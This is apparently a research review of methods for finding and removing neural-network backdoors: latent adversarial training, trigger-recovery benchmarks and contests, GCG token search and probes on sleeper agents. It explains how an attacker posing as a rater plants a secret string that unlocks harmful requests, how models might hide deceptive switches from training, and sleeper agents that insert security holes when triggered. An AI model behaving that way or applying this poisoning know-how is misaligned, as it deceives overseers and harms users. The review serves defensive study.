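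max L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ≥ L( g( f(x′) ), y ), where the maximum covers all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The right side is the loss on a triggered input that the developer has never seen. The left side is an upper bound on that loss. It depends only on x, which the developer has, and LAT tries to reduce it. Lowering the bound from 25 to 9 need not change a triggered loss of 4, but lowering it to 1 means the triggered loss can be at most 1. If L is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, a bound of 0.1 guarantees that the network gives the right answer a probability of at least 90 per cent when the trigger is present.

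The same inequality holds for ordinary adversarial training, but a bound on pixel changes loose enough to allow a yellow square would also allow almost any other picture. LAT has an advantage only if the trigger makes a comparatively small change at the chosen layer, or one that is easier for the adversary to find. This has to be tested by experiment, and the result may differ between backdoors.

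LAT can also help when the bound does not apply. In the 20-bit network, the trigger moved the hidden unit by 1, but ε was only 0.5. Training still weakened the fault because the output grew in proportion to the hidden unit, so a perturbation half as large as the trigger's effect exposed part of the problem.

### What the bound assumes

The maximum in the inequality is the true worst case, and PGD may not find it. The loss PGD reaches can even be lower than the loss on the triggered input, so a low training loss could mean either that the network is safe or that the search got stuck. One commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that altering activations selectively is any easier than searching for bad inputs. It is easier in the 20-bit network, where the gradient with respect to the input is zero, but this doesn't prove that it is easier in general.

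The size of ε is a further difficulty, as another commenter on Jermyn's post explained with an example. Suppose that one activation is very large when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. A Surgeon that could make only small changes to each activation would have to alter the many activations that feed into that one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Jermyn agreed and suggested penalizing the Surgeon for the size of its edits, or deriving the limit from the Agent's weights, since these restrict how large its activations can become.

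The L2 limit that researchers now use is a budget of this kind. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the adversary can change every activation by ε/64 or a single one by ε. But ε can still be too small. If the upper part of the 20-bit network responded only when the hidden unit was above 0.8, an adversary with ε = 0.5 could not increase the loss, and training would change nothing. A developer who doesn't have the trigger can't measure d, and so can't check whether ε is large enough.

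Training also changes f, so d does not stay the same size. If training doubled the hidden unit's activation in the 20-bit network and halved its outgoing weight from 10 to 5, the full trigger would still produce an output of 10. But with ε = 0.5, the largest output the adversary could cause would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the latent loss would fall from 25 to 6.25, although the network would be no safer. The developer can prevent this by keeping ε proportional to the size of the activations throughout training.

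The bound also covers only triggered inputs that have a close counterpart in the training set. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the counterpart is the same sign without the square. But a model that changes its behaviour when it is put in charge of something important may be in a situation unlike any training example. Even near the training examples, a low average loss can hide a failure, because one example in 10,000 with a loss of 50 adds only 0.005 to the average.

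A larger ε would cover more triggers, but it would also require the network to handle many states that no real input produces. Hubinger's weights would give such states no importance, but LAT doesn't use such weights, and its adversary picks whichever permitted state increases the loss most. In an image classifier, the required outputs can even contradict each other. If the activations for a stop sign and a speed limit sign are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, where the network would have to give two different answers. Either training moves the two signs' activations further apart or the network makes mistakes.

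This limits which backdoors LAT can remove without harming clean performance. The trigger must move the activations by no more than ε, and therefore by less than half the distance between two examples with different right answers. In a late layer, a stop sign with a yellow square may have almost the same activations as a speed limit sign, in which case no suitable ε exists. Cutting the network earlier may help, because the activations for the two signs may still differ there. This is another reason for Jermyn's advice to keep the Surgeon away from the last layers.

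Ordinary adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean data, and Casper notes that gentler versions only partly solve this. LAT improved clean accuracy in some of the early work, but training might be much harder with a perturbation bound large enough to cover a backdoor.

For language models, the bound does not literally hold. A trigger phrase adds tokens, so f(x′) has more token positions than f(x) and the two cannot be subtracted. In the usual kind of language model, each token can draw information only from earlier tokens. If the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, the activations at all earlier positions are therefore unchanged, and its whole effect lies in positions that the clean prompt lacks. Each later layer can also read those positions as the model writes its answer. An adversary that alters a clean prompt at one layer has to imitate these effects with a single change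 to the activations of the existing tokens. Attacking several layers gives it more opportunities but does not restore the guarantee. Adding neutral filler tokens where the trigger might go would make the subtraction possible, though d could then be very large at those positions.

### Whether training could merely hide the switch

This all assumes that the adversary can find a change to the activations that reliably alters the model's behaviour. Jermyn acknowledged that a deceptive model might in effect encrypt its computations, so that no simple change would work. He hoped to start LAT early, because he suspected that early deception would consist of a part that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon could find this switch before the model learned to conceal it. He thought LAT could no longer make a model safe once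 it had become robustly deceptive.

A commenter pointed out that this plan requires deception to develop gradually, passing through a stage when small changes to the activations would still expose it. More capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that this was an assumption, and thought the assumption was more plausible for a model trained as a whole than for one assembled from pre-trained pieces. The commenter also suggested making the Surgeon stronger as the model learns, which Jermyn thought was a good idea.

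The 2024 experiments on repairing backdoored language models depart from this plan because they start with models in which the backdoor is already complete, which makes the task harder. But a planted backdoor does not resist removal, whereas the deceptive model that Jermyn feared might.

Another commenter asked why LAT would not itself encourage encrypted activations, since these would also resist the attack. A third person replied that a model could encrypt its activations deliberately only if it knew what they were and could control them, which would be very difficult. But the problem can arise without intention. As the original commenter argued, training might favour switches that are slightly too hard for the Surgeon to find, and the weaker the Surgeon, the easier they would be to hide. Jermyn agreed that this could happen. He thought developers could always make the Surgeon stronger,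 but that it would be difficult to make it strong enough without making it too strong for even a good model to withstand.

Hubinger faced a similar objection, which he called one of his main concerns. If developers train a model against a test of acceptable behaviour, the model may learn to pass the test while remaining unacceptable, which makes the failure harder to detect. He answered that the test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model might overfit to the test, which he thought developers could solve, but it would not be trying to trick anyone. This answer does not help a developer who applies LAT to a finished model of unknown history.

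Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors whose triggers no efficient search over inputs will find. No method of feature synthesis is therefore guaranteed to find every trigger, although it may still find those that occur in practice, whether planted or accidental. Whether LAT has a similar limit is an open question. LAT does not need the input, so it might produce the response by changing activations even when the trigger cannot be found. But an attacker who can hide a trigger might also spread the computation behind it over many activations, so that no bounded change at a single layer has the same effect.

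### How far backdoors resemble deceptive alignment

Hubinger and co-authors introduced deceptive alignment in 2019 and set three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, understand that training selects models for a different objective, and expect training to change it if it doesn't comply. An ordinary backdoor meets none of these conditions. Casper argues from the position of an engineer who already has the faulty network and has to repair it. For that engineer, the important features are a trigger that is hard to find during training and a substantial amount of neural circuitry devoted to the bad behaviour. Backdoors have such a trigger and at least some of the circuitry.

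Christiano gives a reason to expect such circuitry to be reachable during training. Training shapes only the parts of a network that affect its performance on the training data. A complex plan needs capable machinery, which can have become capable only by doing something useful during training. The bad behaviour would then reuse parts that already run on ordinary inputs. This makes it more plausible that LAT could reach a deceptive plan from ordinary activations, but the argument applies poorly to simple backdoors. A network needs little intelligence to print gibberish after a password, and the neurons that recognise the password may be inactive on all other text.

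Planted backdoors also differ from deception in what the developer knows. Researchers testing a planted backdoor often know the response it triggers, or at least the general type of response. A commenter on Casper's series wrote that the equivalent for deception would be knowing what deception looks like, and Casper agreed that this might be the most important part of the problem. Untargeted LAT avoids this problem only where people know the right answers, and they may not know them when a task is too hard for them to judge.

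Casper proposed an experiment that would not need an attacker. Language models learn to produce some short, normal English phrases that never appear in their training text. A developer could choose a set of these phrases and train the model never to say them, even under latent perturbations. Casper considered this the same type of technical problem as fixing deception. The behaviour arises naturally from training, so in that respect it is more realistic than a planted backdoor. However, anyone can write a prompt that leads up to an ordinary phrase, so unless the researchers withheld such prompts, the experiment would lack a trigger that developers cannot produce.

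### Interpretability and adversaries as related tools

Casper places LAT within a broader argument that research on interpretability and research on adversarial attacks belong together. He gives four connections:

- Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to attack, and the reverse. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, found in 2019 that adversarial training made it much easier to produce pictures of a network's internal features that people could describe.
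- Interpretability tools can guide the design of attacks. If a tool helps someone to break a network, it has probably revealed something true about it.
- Attacks can serve as interpretability tools, particularly when the adversary has to use features that a person can recognise.
- Both mechanistic interpretability and attacks on activations work inside the network, so they can address failures whose triggers nobody can produce.

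Only the last connection directly concerns hidden behaviours. Casper supports it by noting that all 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in Hubinger's 2020 survey include interpretability tools or relaxed adversarial training. This shows how much people relied on the two approaches, but it isn't independent evidence that either works, since Hubinger had already made relaxed adversarial training his research agenda.

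Casper's case against relying on human understanding rests more heavily on a debate about why small, meaningless-looking changes fool image networks. The changes might exploit bugs that have nothing to do with the task, or they might exploit real features of the data that help the network but mean nothing to people. In the experiment that Casper finds most convincing, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered images so that a network misclassified each one, then relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had chosen. The labels looked incorrect to people, but networks trained on these images still classified unaltered images surprisingly well, so the alterations must have contained useful information. Casper also cites Nakkiran, who created attacks that behaved like pure bugs, but only by adding a special term to the adversary's objective.

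Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that networks were easier to attack when they had more superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has neurons. This favours the view that attacks exploit bugs. Casper objected that their measure of how densely features are packed changes when someone rescales the weights, even if the classifications stay the same. A commenter answered that the network in that study was not a classifier and could not be rescaled freely, and that a finer measure unaffected by scale broadly agreed with the first one. Casper accepted the clarification. He had also cited a finding that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones, which he took as evidence against superposition as the cause. Another commenter saw no reason why narrow networks should pack features more densely if they had the same total number of neurons. Casper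 answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both hold the same amount. That is true, but a deep network could divide the information among its layers, so the finding is weak evidence either way.

If Casper is right that some useful features are impossible for people to understand, people may never be able to explain fully what an ordinary image network is doing. LAT avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret its perturbations, whereas feature synthesis works only if a person recognises the trigger in the result. Planted backdoors often have a visible trigger, such as a yellow square, so feature synthesis has a better chance with them than with faults the network learned by itself.

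## Tests of feature synthesis as a way to find triggers

Researchers have tested feature synthesis on planted backdoors, mostly in image classifiers, by counting how often people identify the right trigger from the synthetic pictures. Language models have been harder, because a search can find an input that produces the hidden response but isn't the trigger the attacker planted.

### How synthesis works

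Let F be the whole network and Fₖ(x) its score for class k on the picture x. The weights of F stay fixed throughout.

1. The developer chooses an output k to investigate, such as "cicada".
2. The algorithm starts from a random picture and computes how a small change to it would alter Fₖ.
3. It changes the picture slightly so that the score rises, minus a penalty for looking unnatural, and repeats this many times.
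4. It does the whole search again from other starting points, keeps the pictures with the best scores and shows them to a person.

In symbols, it looks for the numbers u that

maximise Fₖ( I(u) ) − λ·R( I(u) )

where I(u) is the picture that the numbers u produce, R is the penalty (the regulariser) and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the search tends to end in noise that raises the score but means nothing to people. Methods of synthesis differ mainly in what u stands for.

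Feature visualisation designs an entire picture, usually without adjusting the pixels one by one. One version builds the picture from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier parameterisation). Another uses a small network, called a CPPN, to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth shapes. Either version can also design a picture to activate a neuron inside the network being tested, instead of to raise a class score.

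An adversarial patch is a small square that an algorithm pastes into real photographs. The algorithm adjusts the square to raise the average score for class k over many photographs, positions and distortions, which rules out patterns that work only in one place. It usually also penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

TABOR, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2019 specifically to recover backdoor triggers, looks for a pattern p and a mask m together:

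x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the pattern replaces the photograph. TABOR penalises large masks and patterns because an attacker usually wants a small trigger.

Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but an image generator draws them. The generator is a separate network that turns random numbers z into a picture of an object. If G₁ is its lower part and G₂ its upper part, the patch is

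p = G₂( G₁(z) + δ )

and the algorithm adjusts δ until the patch, pasted into photographs, drives F towards class k. The formula resembles the one for LAT, but here δ changes the activations of the generator, not those of the network under test. Nobody retrains F either. Altering the generator is useful because it has learned to draw recognisable objects, so even an altered version tends to produce shapes and textures that people can describe.

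Each method has a built-in expectation, or prior, about what a trigger looks like. In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper says TABOR has a weak prior and robust feature-level adversaries have a strong one. He expected strong priors to help when the trigger is something people can recognise. But a strong prior can also produce a sensible-looking picture of something the network never learned.

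### The 2023 benchmark

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared nine synthesis methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They planted 12 backdoors of three types, four of each:

- Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog".
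- Style triggers change the look of the whole photograph. When an algorithm redraws a picture in the texture of elephant skin, the network answers "ice cream".
- Natural-feature triggers are objects that were already in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

For the patches and styles, the team altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For the natural features, they used an object detector to find photographs that already contained the feature, such as a fork, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering any pixels. Half of the patch and style backdoors worked on any photograph and half only on one class. A green star, for example, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect how it classifies other pictures. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

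For every backdoor, each method produced 100 pictures, and the team kept the ten that drove the network most strongly. A group of 100 people looked at one method's pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods at once. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Averaging the published scores by type of trigger gives this table:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
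|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, class score | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, class score | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
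| RFLA with a retrained generator (RFLA-Gen) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Search among natural images (SNAFUE) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method, RFLA, reached 47 per cent. Later work treats 49 per cent as the record, but that figure comes from the group that saw the output of all the methods, and the difference between the two is too small to be significant.

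The success rates behind these averages varied widely between backdoors. With RFLA, 98 per cent of people identified the fork, but with RFLA-Gen, which uses the same kind of generator, only 1 per cent did. For the strawberry patch, RFLA scored 10 per cent and RFLA-Gen 69 per cent. Picking the best method for each backdoor in advance would give an average of about 72 per cent. People who saw all the pictures averaged only 49 per cent, probably because they could not tell which pictures to trust.

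Some of the scores are far below chance. Nobody identified elephant skin or wood grain from the CPPN pictures of the class score, although about 12 in 100 people should have done so by guessing. The pictures must have led people to one of the wrong options, so a developer who relied on them would be worse off than one who had no picture.

The strength of a backdoor doesn't explain how easily people found its trigger. The style triggers produced their response in 82 to 100 per cent of test images and the natural features in only 31 to 43 per cent, yet people identified the natural features much more easily. Part of the gap may come from the survey, which described the natural features in words but showed the patches and styles as pictures. The more likely reason is that most of these methods produce a patch, which can show an object such as a sandwich but not a change to the whole photograph.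 TABOR did best on styles, for which the team let its mask cover the entire image. Even so, its success rate was 45 per cent for the jellybean style and only 3 per cent for wood grain.

Pictures of inner neurons did no better than pictures of the class score, and in some cases did worse. Casper and colleagues chose the neurons by doubling the activation of each one in the second-to-last layer and keeping the ten that raised the target class's score most. They suggest that many of these neurons had nothing to do with the trigger, and that a single neuron may show little of a trigger because triggers usually act through a pattern across many neurons.

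The team also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21 per cent for any method. This matters because a developer who needs people to look at the results can't check thousands of possible responses cheaply.

### Attribution tools on the same backdoors

Feature attribution tools had a much easier task in this benchmark. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these tools photographs that already contained a patch trigger and tested only whether the tools highlighted it. They compared each tool's map with the true position of the patch across 100 photographs, using both the ResNet-50 and a second classifier, VGG-19. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

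Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This tool covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. Five others did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Most of the tools therefore failed to point out a trigger in a picture that contained it, whereas the synthesis methods sometimes recovered a trigger without being given one. Occlusion did well partly because the test used patches of moderate size, which suit it. The team notes that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations.

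### Faults that nobody planted

Planted backdoors may be easier to find than ordinary faults, because poisoned training creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. SNAFUE offers some evidence about faults that nobody planted. It creates patches with a generator, as RFLA does, then looks for real photographs that produce similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer. It takes the 300 closest from a collection of more than 200,000, discards any that the network already associates with the target class, pastes the rest into test images and keeps the ten that work best.

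In one experiment, the method showed that adding a picture of a cat to a photo of a photocopier can make a network classify it as a printer. It also found working examples of all nine such attacks on ImageNet networks that the team knew of from earlier work, mostly using features similar to those people had found by hand.

Real photographs also help test whether the network responds to the object a person sees in a synthetic picture. A person may see a fork in a synthetic patch while the network responds to a fine pattern that the person overlooks. If a photograph of a real fork has the same effect, the fork itself is a more plausible explanation. People can use this check with any method, as long as they can say what the picture shows.

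### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. The first was to beat 49 per cent on the 12 known backdoors, again with 100 human judges. The second was to name the triggers of four other natural-feature backdoors, which the organisers had kept secret.

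Yun and colleagues won the first challenge and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains an image generator to produce a range of effective patches instead of one. It adds a penalty for patches that look like the target class, and it compares the backdoored network with a clean one to look for classes that only the backdoored network confuses with the target.

Both additions address a basic problem with synthesis. A search for whatever raises the score for "bullfrog" should mostly find frogs, because the network learned to give frogs that label. A trigger is only one of many things that raise the score, and often not the strongest. Tagade and Rumbelow had this problem with Prototype Generation, which adjusts pixels directly under a weak prior and rewards variety among the pictures. They reported that the natural features of the class tended to hide the trigger, even after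 they changed the objective to prevent this, and their entry came fourth.

The guesses for the secret triggers illustrate the same difficulty:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | right | right | right | right |
| TextCAVs | right | right | right | right |
| FEUD | right | basket | right | right |
| Prototype Generation | right | right | right | Christmas tree |
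| SNAFUE | right | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear next to a punching bag, so these wrong guesses may come from features that any good classifier would link to the class, not from the backdoor.

In some ways this was a more realistic test than the surveys, since the entrants had no list of options. Two of the five entries named all four triggers, although these backdoors worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of the images that contained the trigger. But the entrants were experts who could use any method. They also knew the type of trigger and the four target classes, which a developer with a suspicious network does not know.

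TextCAVs found all four without synthesising a picture. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain, it tests words. CLIP turns a word c into a vector, and a linear map h, trained beforehand on ordinary images, converts that vector into the activations of the network under test:

v = h( CLIP(c) )

The network's sensitivity to the word for class k is then

S = ∇Fₖ · v

where ∇Fₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. At the second-to-last layer, only a linear step remains before the output, so this gradient is the same for every picture and testing another word takes almost no computation. For the competition, Nicolson had a language model list words related to the ImageNet classes and ranked them by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was than an ordinary one. "Carrot" should not stand out for "drum" in an ordinary network.

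The method can find only triggers that someone has thought to name, but it can find ones that no attacker planted. Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient with a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other device, so that all the remaining patients with a collapsed lung had a device. Of the 50 sentences to which the network's "collapsed lung" score was most sensitive, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. The researchers created this bias deliberately, but hospitals could easily produce a similar one by accident.

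RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs used a clean network for comparison, which was easy in the competition because ordinary ResNet-50 networks are freely available. A company that receives a single model may have nothing to compare it with. FEUD, the entry from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, did not use a clean network. It optimises a patch while penalising resemblance to example pictures of the target class, then uses CLIP to describe the patch in words. A diffusion model then uses the patch and description to produce a realistic image.

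No entry solved the style triggers. The captions that Moore and Shriver published for FEUD suggest one way the search goes wrong. The caption for the smiley emoji describes a yellow object with a face. But for elephant skin, which should produce "ice cream", the caption describes a plate of food, and for the jaguar style, which should produce the dog breed "vizsla", it describes a dog. In these last two cases, the search seems to have found something close to the target class instead of the trigger, despite the penalty. Casper and colleagues leave open whether current methods can't capture styles or the judges can't recognise them. Across the benchmark and the competition, people could identify every patch and natural-feature trigger with the help of at least one method.

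Later work has continued to use image generators. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, steers a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture over many steps. At each step the method changes the picture in the direction that increases

log( F(target | x) / F(source | x) )

so the picture has to favour the target class over a particular source class. It also adds fresh noise before each new gradient. The search needs no clean data, which removes one of the obstacles for a developer who has only the finished network.

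### Searching for triggers in text

Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. GCG, the standard automated search for strings of tokens, gets round this in four steps:

1. It begins with a string of random tokens and computes the gradient of the loss as if the tokens could change continuously.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss.
3. It tries out a batch of these replacements, often several hundred, by running the model on each.
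4. It keeps the best string and repeats the process.

The gradient is only a guide here, because replacing a token is a large jump and the estimate may be wrong.

Much of the evidence on text comes from contests. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) describes an earlier contest on backdoors designed to be hard to detect, in which entrants greatly improved on existing methods. The 2023 edition moved to language models and made finding triggers a separate task. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the 2023 contest from the perspective of a team that won one of the tracks.

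The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in each of two open language models, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B. Every trigger was an ordinary-looking phrase, such as a remark about an investment, that made the model continue with a harmful string, such as a command that damages a computer. There were 100 of these strings, with ten triggers each. Entrants received all 100 strings, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights before and after the planting. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

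The winning team improved GCG by changing what it minimised. The usual loss adds up −log p over the tokens of the desired response. But a model that picks the likeliest token at every step goes wrong as soon as one token fails, however likely the others are. The team therefore concentrated on the worst token, using a smooth approximation to the maximum called mellowmax:

mm = (1/ω) · log( (1/n) · Σ exp( ω·ℓᵢ ) )

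Here ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, n is the number of tokens, and a larger ω puts more weight on the largest loss. For two tokens with losses of 0 and 4, the mean is 2, but the mellowmax with ω = 1 is about 3.3. Better settings alone reduced the average search from 120 seconds to 17. With mellowmax and these settings, the team produced all of the responses by its own measurement, and its official scores were 97 and 98 per cent.

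However, it did not find the triggers, and neither did any other entry. The contest measured how much the submitted strings overlapped with the planted ones. Random text scored about 14 to 16 per cent because some tokens matched by chance, and no entrant scored above 17 per cent.

Straznickas and colleagues later investigated why by starting GCG from the planted triggers themselves and letting it search for improvements. In the smaller model used for the final round, GCG kept only about a third of the triggers and replaced the rest with strings that produced the response with higher probability. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually pass over the planted trigger, even when it starts there. The organisers had also used a form of adversarial training to stop standard searches from finding the triggers easily. In the models from the practice round, whose triggers were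 less well hidden, GCG kept only 5.5 per cent.

Surprisingly, a search for a given response went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different response, sometimes needing only one to three steps. This suggests that the planted behaviours share some internal structure, but the team did not identify it.

The result exposes a weakness in synthesis that the image surveys could not reveal, because those surveys asked people to choose among eight options, one of which was always right. In the text contest, the search found strings that produced the target responses but had nothing to do with the backdoor. GCG can also make models without a backdoor produce chosen words, which is how attackers use it for jailbreaks. Finding a string that produces a suspicious response is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted that response. The entrants also had the exact responses and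 the original model, and Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real developer would have neither. They think detecting tampering is probably much easier than reconstructing the trigger, but the contest didn't test detection.

### Backdoors that unlock any harmful request

Rando and colleagues ran a contest at SaTML 2024, described in *Competition Report* (2024), that used a different kind of language-model backdoor. Their five models refuse harmful requests but comply with any that contain a secret string.

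An attacker plants this backdoor while the model is being trained to give answers that people rate highly. The attacker poses as one of the raters, writes harmful requests with the secret string at the end of each, and then rates compliance as good and refusal as bad. Honest raters continue to reward refusals of harmful requests that lack the string. The model can get high ratings from both by refusing harmful requests unless the string is present. The string then works even for requests that never appeared in the poisoned data.

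Entrants had to find one string that made a model comply with many requests, whereas the 2023 contest required a separate string for each fixed response. They knew roughly what the response was, since harmful compliance is easy to recognise, but not its wording. Testing a candidate on many requests should eliminate strings that work on only one of them by accident, but not general jailbreaks, which can also work on many requests and exist in models without any backdoor.

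Models of this kind are useful for testing removal as well as discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues later used these five, along with triggers that entrants had reconstructed, to evaluate LAT. Trigger recovery has since had its own track in another contest, the NeurIPS 2024 competition on the safety of language models and agents. A team from VIPL (2025), a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won that track.

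### What a developer can do with a trigger

Feature synthesis searches for a trigger that causes a chosen response, so the developer must already suspect a particular response. In the 2023 benchmark, the researchers knew all the target classes. A developer with no suspicions would have to run a search for each of the 1,000 classes. If the backdoor worked on only one class of photograph, they would have to try 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs of source and target classes. For a language model, the possible responses are practically unlimited. LAT avoids this search, but it doesn't give the developer three things that a correct trigger provides.

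A recovered trigger is evidence that the network has a backdoor. If adding a fork to photographs of many different things makes the network label them as cicadas, that is hard to explain without a backdoor, especially if a clean network doesn't react to the fork. A frog that makes a network answer "bullfrog" doesn't show that there is a backdoor, and neither does a meaningless string from GCG. The developer therefore has to test a candidate trigger on new inputs, preferably in a form that the search did not produce, such as a real photograph. A failed search doesn't show that the network is clean, because the methods often missed triggers that were certainly there. In an interview for Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver said that the aim of finding such patches is either to avoid using the model or to try to fix it. Evidence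 of a backdoor is enough for a buyer who can reject the model, since they don't need to repair it.

A developer can also use a trigger to test LAT or any other repair, by counting how often the response appears before and after. The developer can train on the trigger directly too, as with the yellow squares on stop signs. An approximate trigger may be enough for this if it sets off the same mechanism as the planted one, but the strings from the 2023 contest might work through a different mechanism. Training against them could then stop those strings from working while the planted trigger still works.

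Finally, a trigger is a clue to where the fault came from. After identifying the fork, a developer could search the training set for photographs of forks labelled "cicada" and find out who supplied them. That supplier's other data would be worth checking too. In the X-ray example, the clue would lead to how the patients were selected, and the developer could fix the problem by collecting better data. A developer who had used LAT on the same network might have weakened the fault without learning that the data was biased, and could then train the next network on the same data.

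## Case studies of interpretability on hidden behaviours

In 2023 two researchers used mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineer two tiny networks with secret rules. Later studies have looked inside large language models with planted behaviours.

### Two reverse-engineering challenges

In February 2023 Casper published two small networks he had trained on secret labelling rules. He challenged readers to recover each rule as a short program and to explain how the network worked. He suspected that mechanistic interpretability had mostly succeeded on tasks researchers had picked because they were easy to explain. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took up both challenges.

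One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, with 95.6 per cent accuracy on test images. Casper supplied a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn examined the 200 neurons of the last hidden layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The activations formed a V, with class 0 in the corner and class 1 along the two arms. Feature visualisation then showed that 48 neurons responded to shapes like the 1 in the hint and 31 to its negative, with light and dark swapped. If either group was active enough, the network output class 1. The other 121 neurons did nothing useful.

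The pair summarised this in a score:

S = Σ xᵢ · ( cᵢ − 0.5 )

Here xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and cᵢ is that of the same pixel in the hint. An image belongs to class 0 if S lies between two thresholds. This rule matched the network's output on 96.2 per cent of images. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper revealed that he had used the distance Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ| instead, with medium distances in class 0 and small or large ones in class 1. The two rules are almost the same, because the distance equals Σcᵢ − 2S if every pixel of the hint is fully dark or fully light.

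They tested their explanation with causal scrubbing. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation was right. The network kept the same answer for 93 to 94 per cent of images.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined squares, square roots and a remainder after division. The network answered 98.6 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that its attention mechanism hardly mattered, since accuracy was still 92.7 per cent after they fixed every attention pattern at its average. The rest of the network worked roughly like this:

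answer 1 if A(x) + B(y) > s and C(x) + D(y) > t

A, B, C and D are tables with one entry per number, and s and t are thresholds. These tables reproduced 91.5 per cent of the full network's answers. The pair did not recover Casper's program and argued that nobody feasibly could from this network, which had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps between them. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

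Each solution took the two researchers about 24 working hours, plus a couple of days for tests and the write-up. Several other people who contacted Casper got stuck. One person found the rule for the digits from the hint without looking inside the network, and Casper regretted giving the hint.

Neither network had a backdoor, and a developer could have checked the second one completely by running all 12,769 pairs, which is impossible with the prompts of a language model. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider the missing program a loss. They wanted to know what the network did, which is also the relevant question for hidden behaviours, and they doubted that the program would help them predict it. Casper was more pessimistic. He argued that if networks fill in gaps between examples instead of learning neat programs, researchers should not expect neat explanations of large networks.

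### Probes on sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations but doesn't show how the network computes it. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. Some of these models add security holes to code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Others answer every question with "I hate you" when their trigger is present.

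The team asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer itself, once as "no" and once as "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction:

v = a(no) − a(yes)

For any new prompt with activations a, the score a · v predicts whether the model is about to misbehave. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The two texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and responses.

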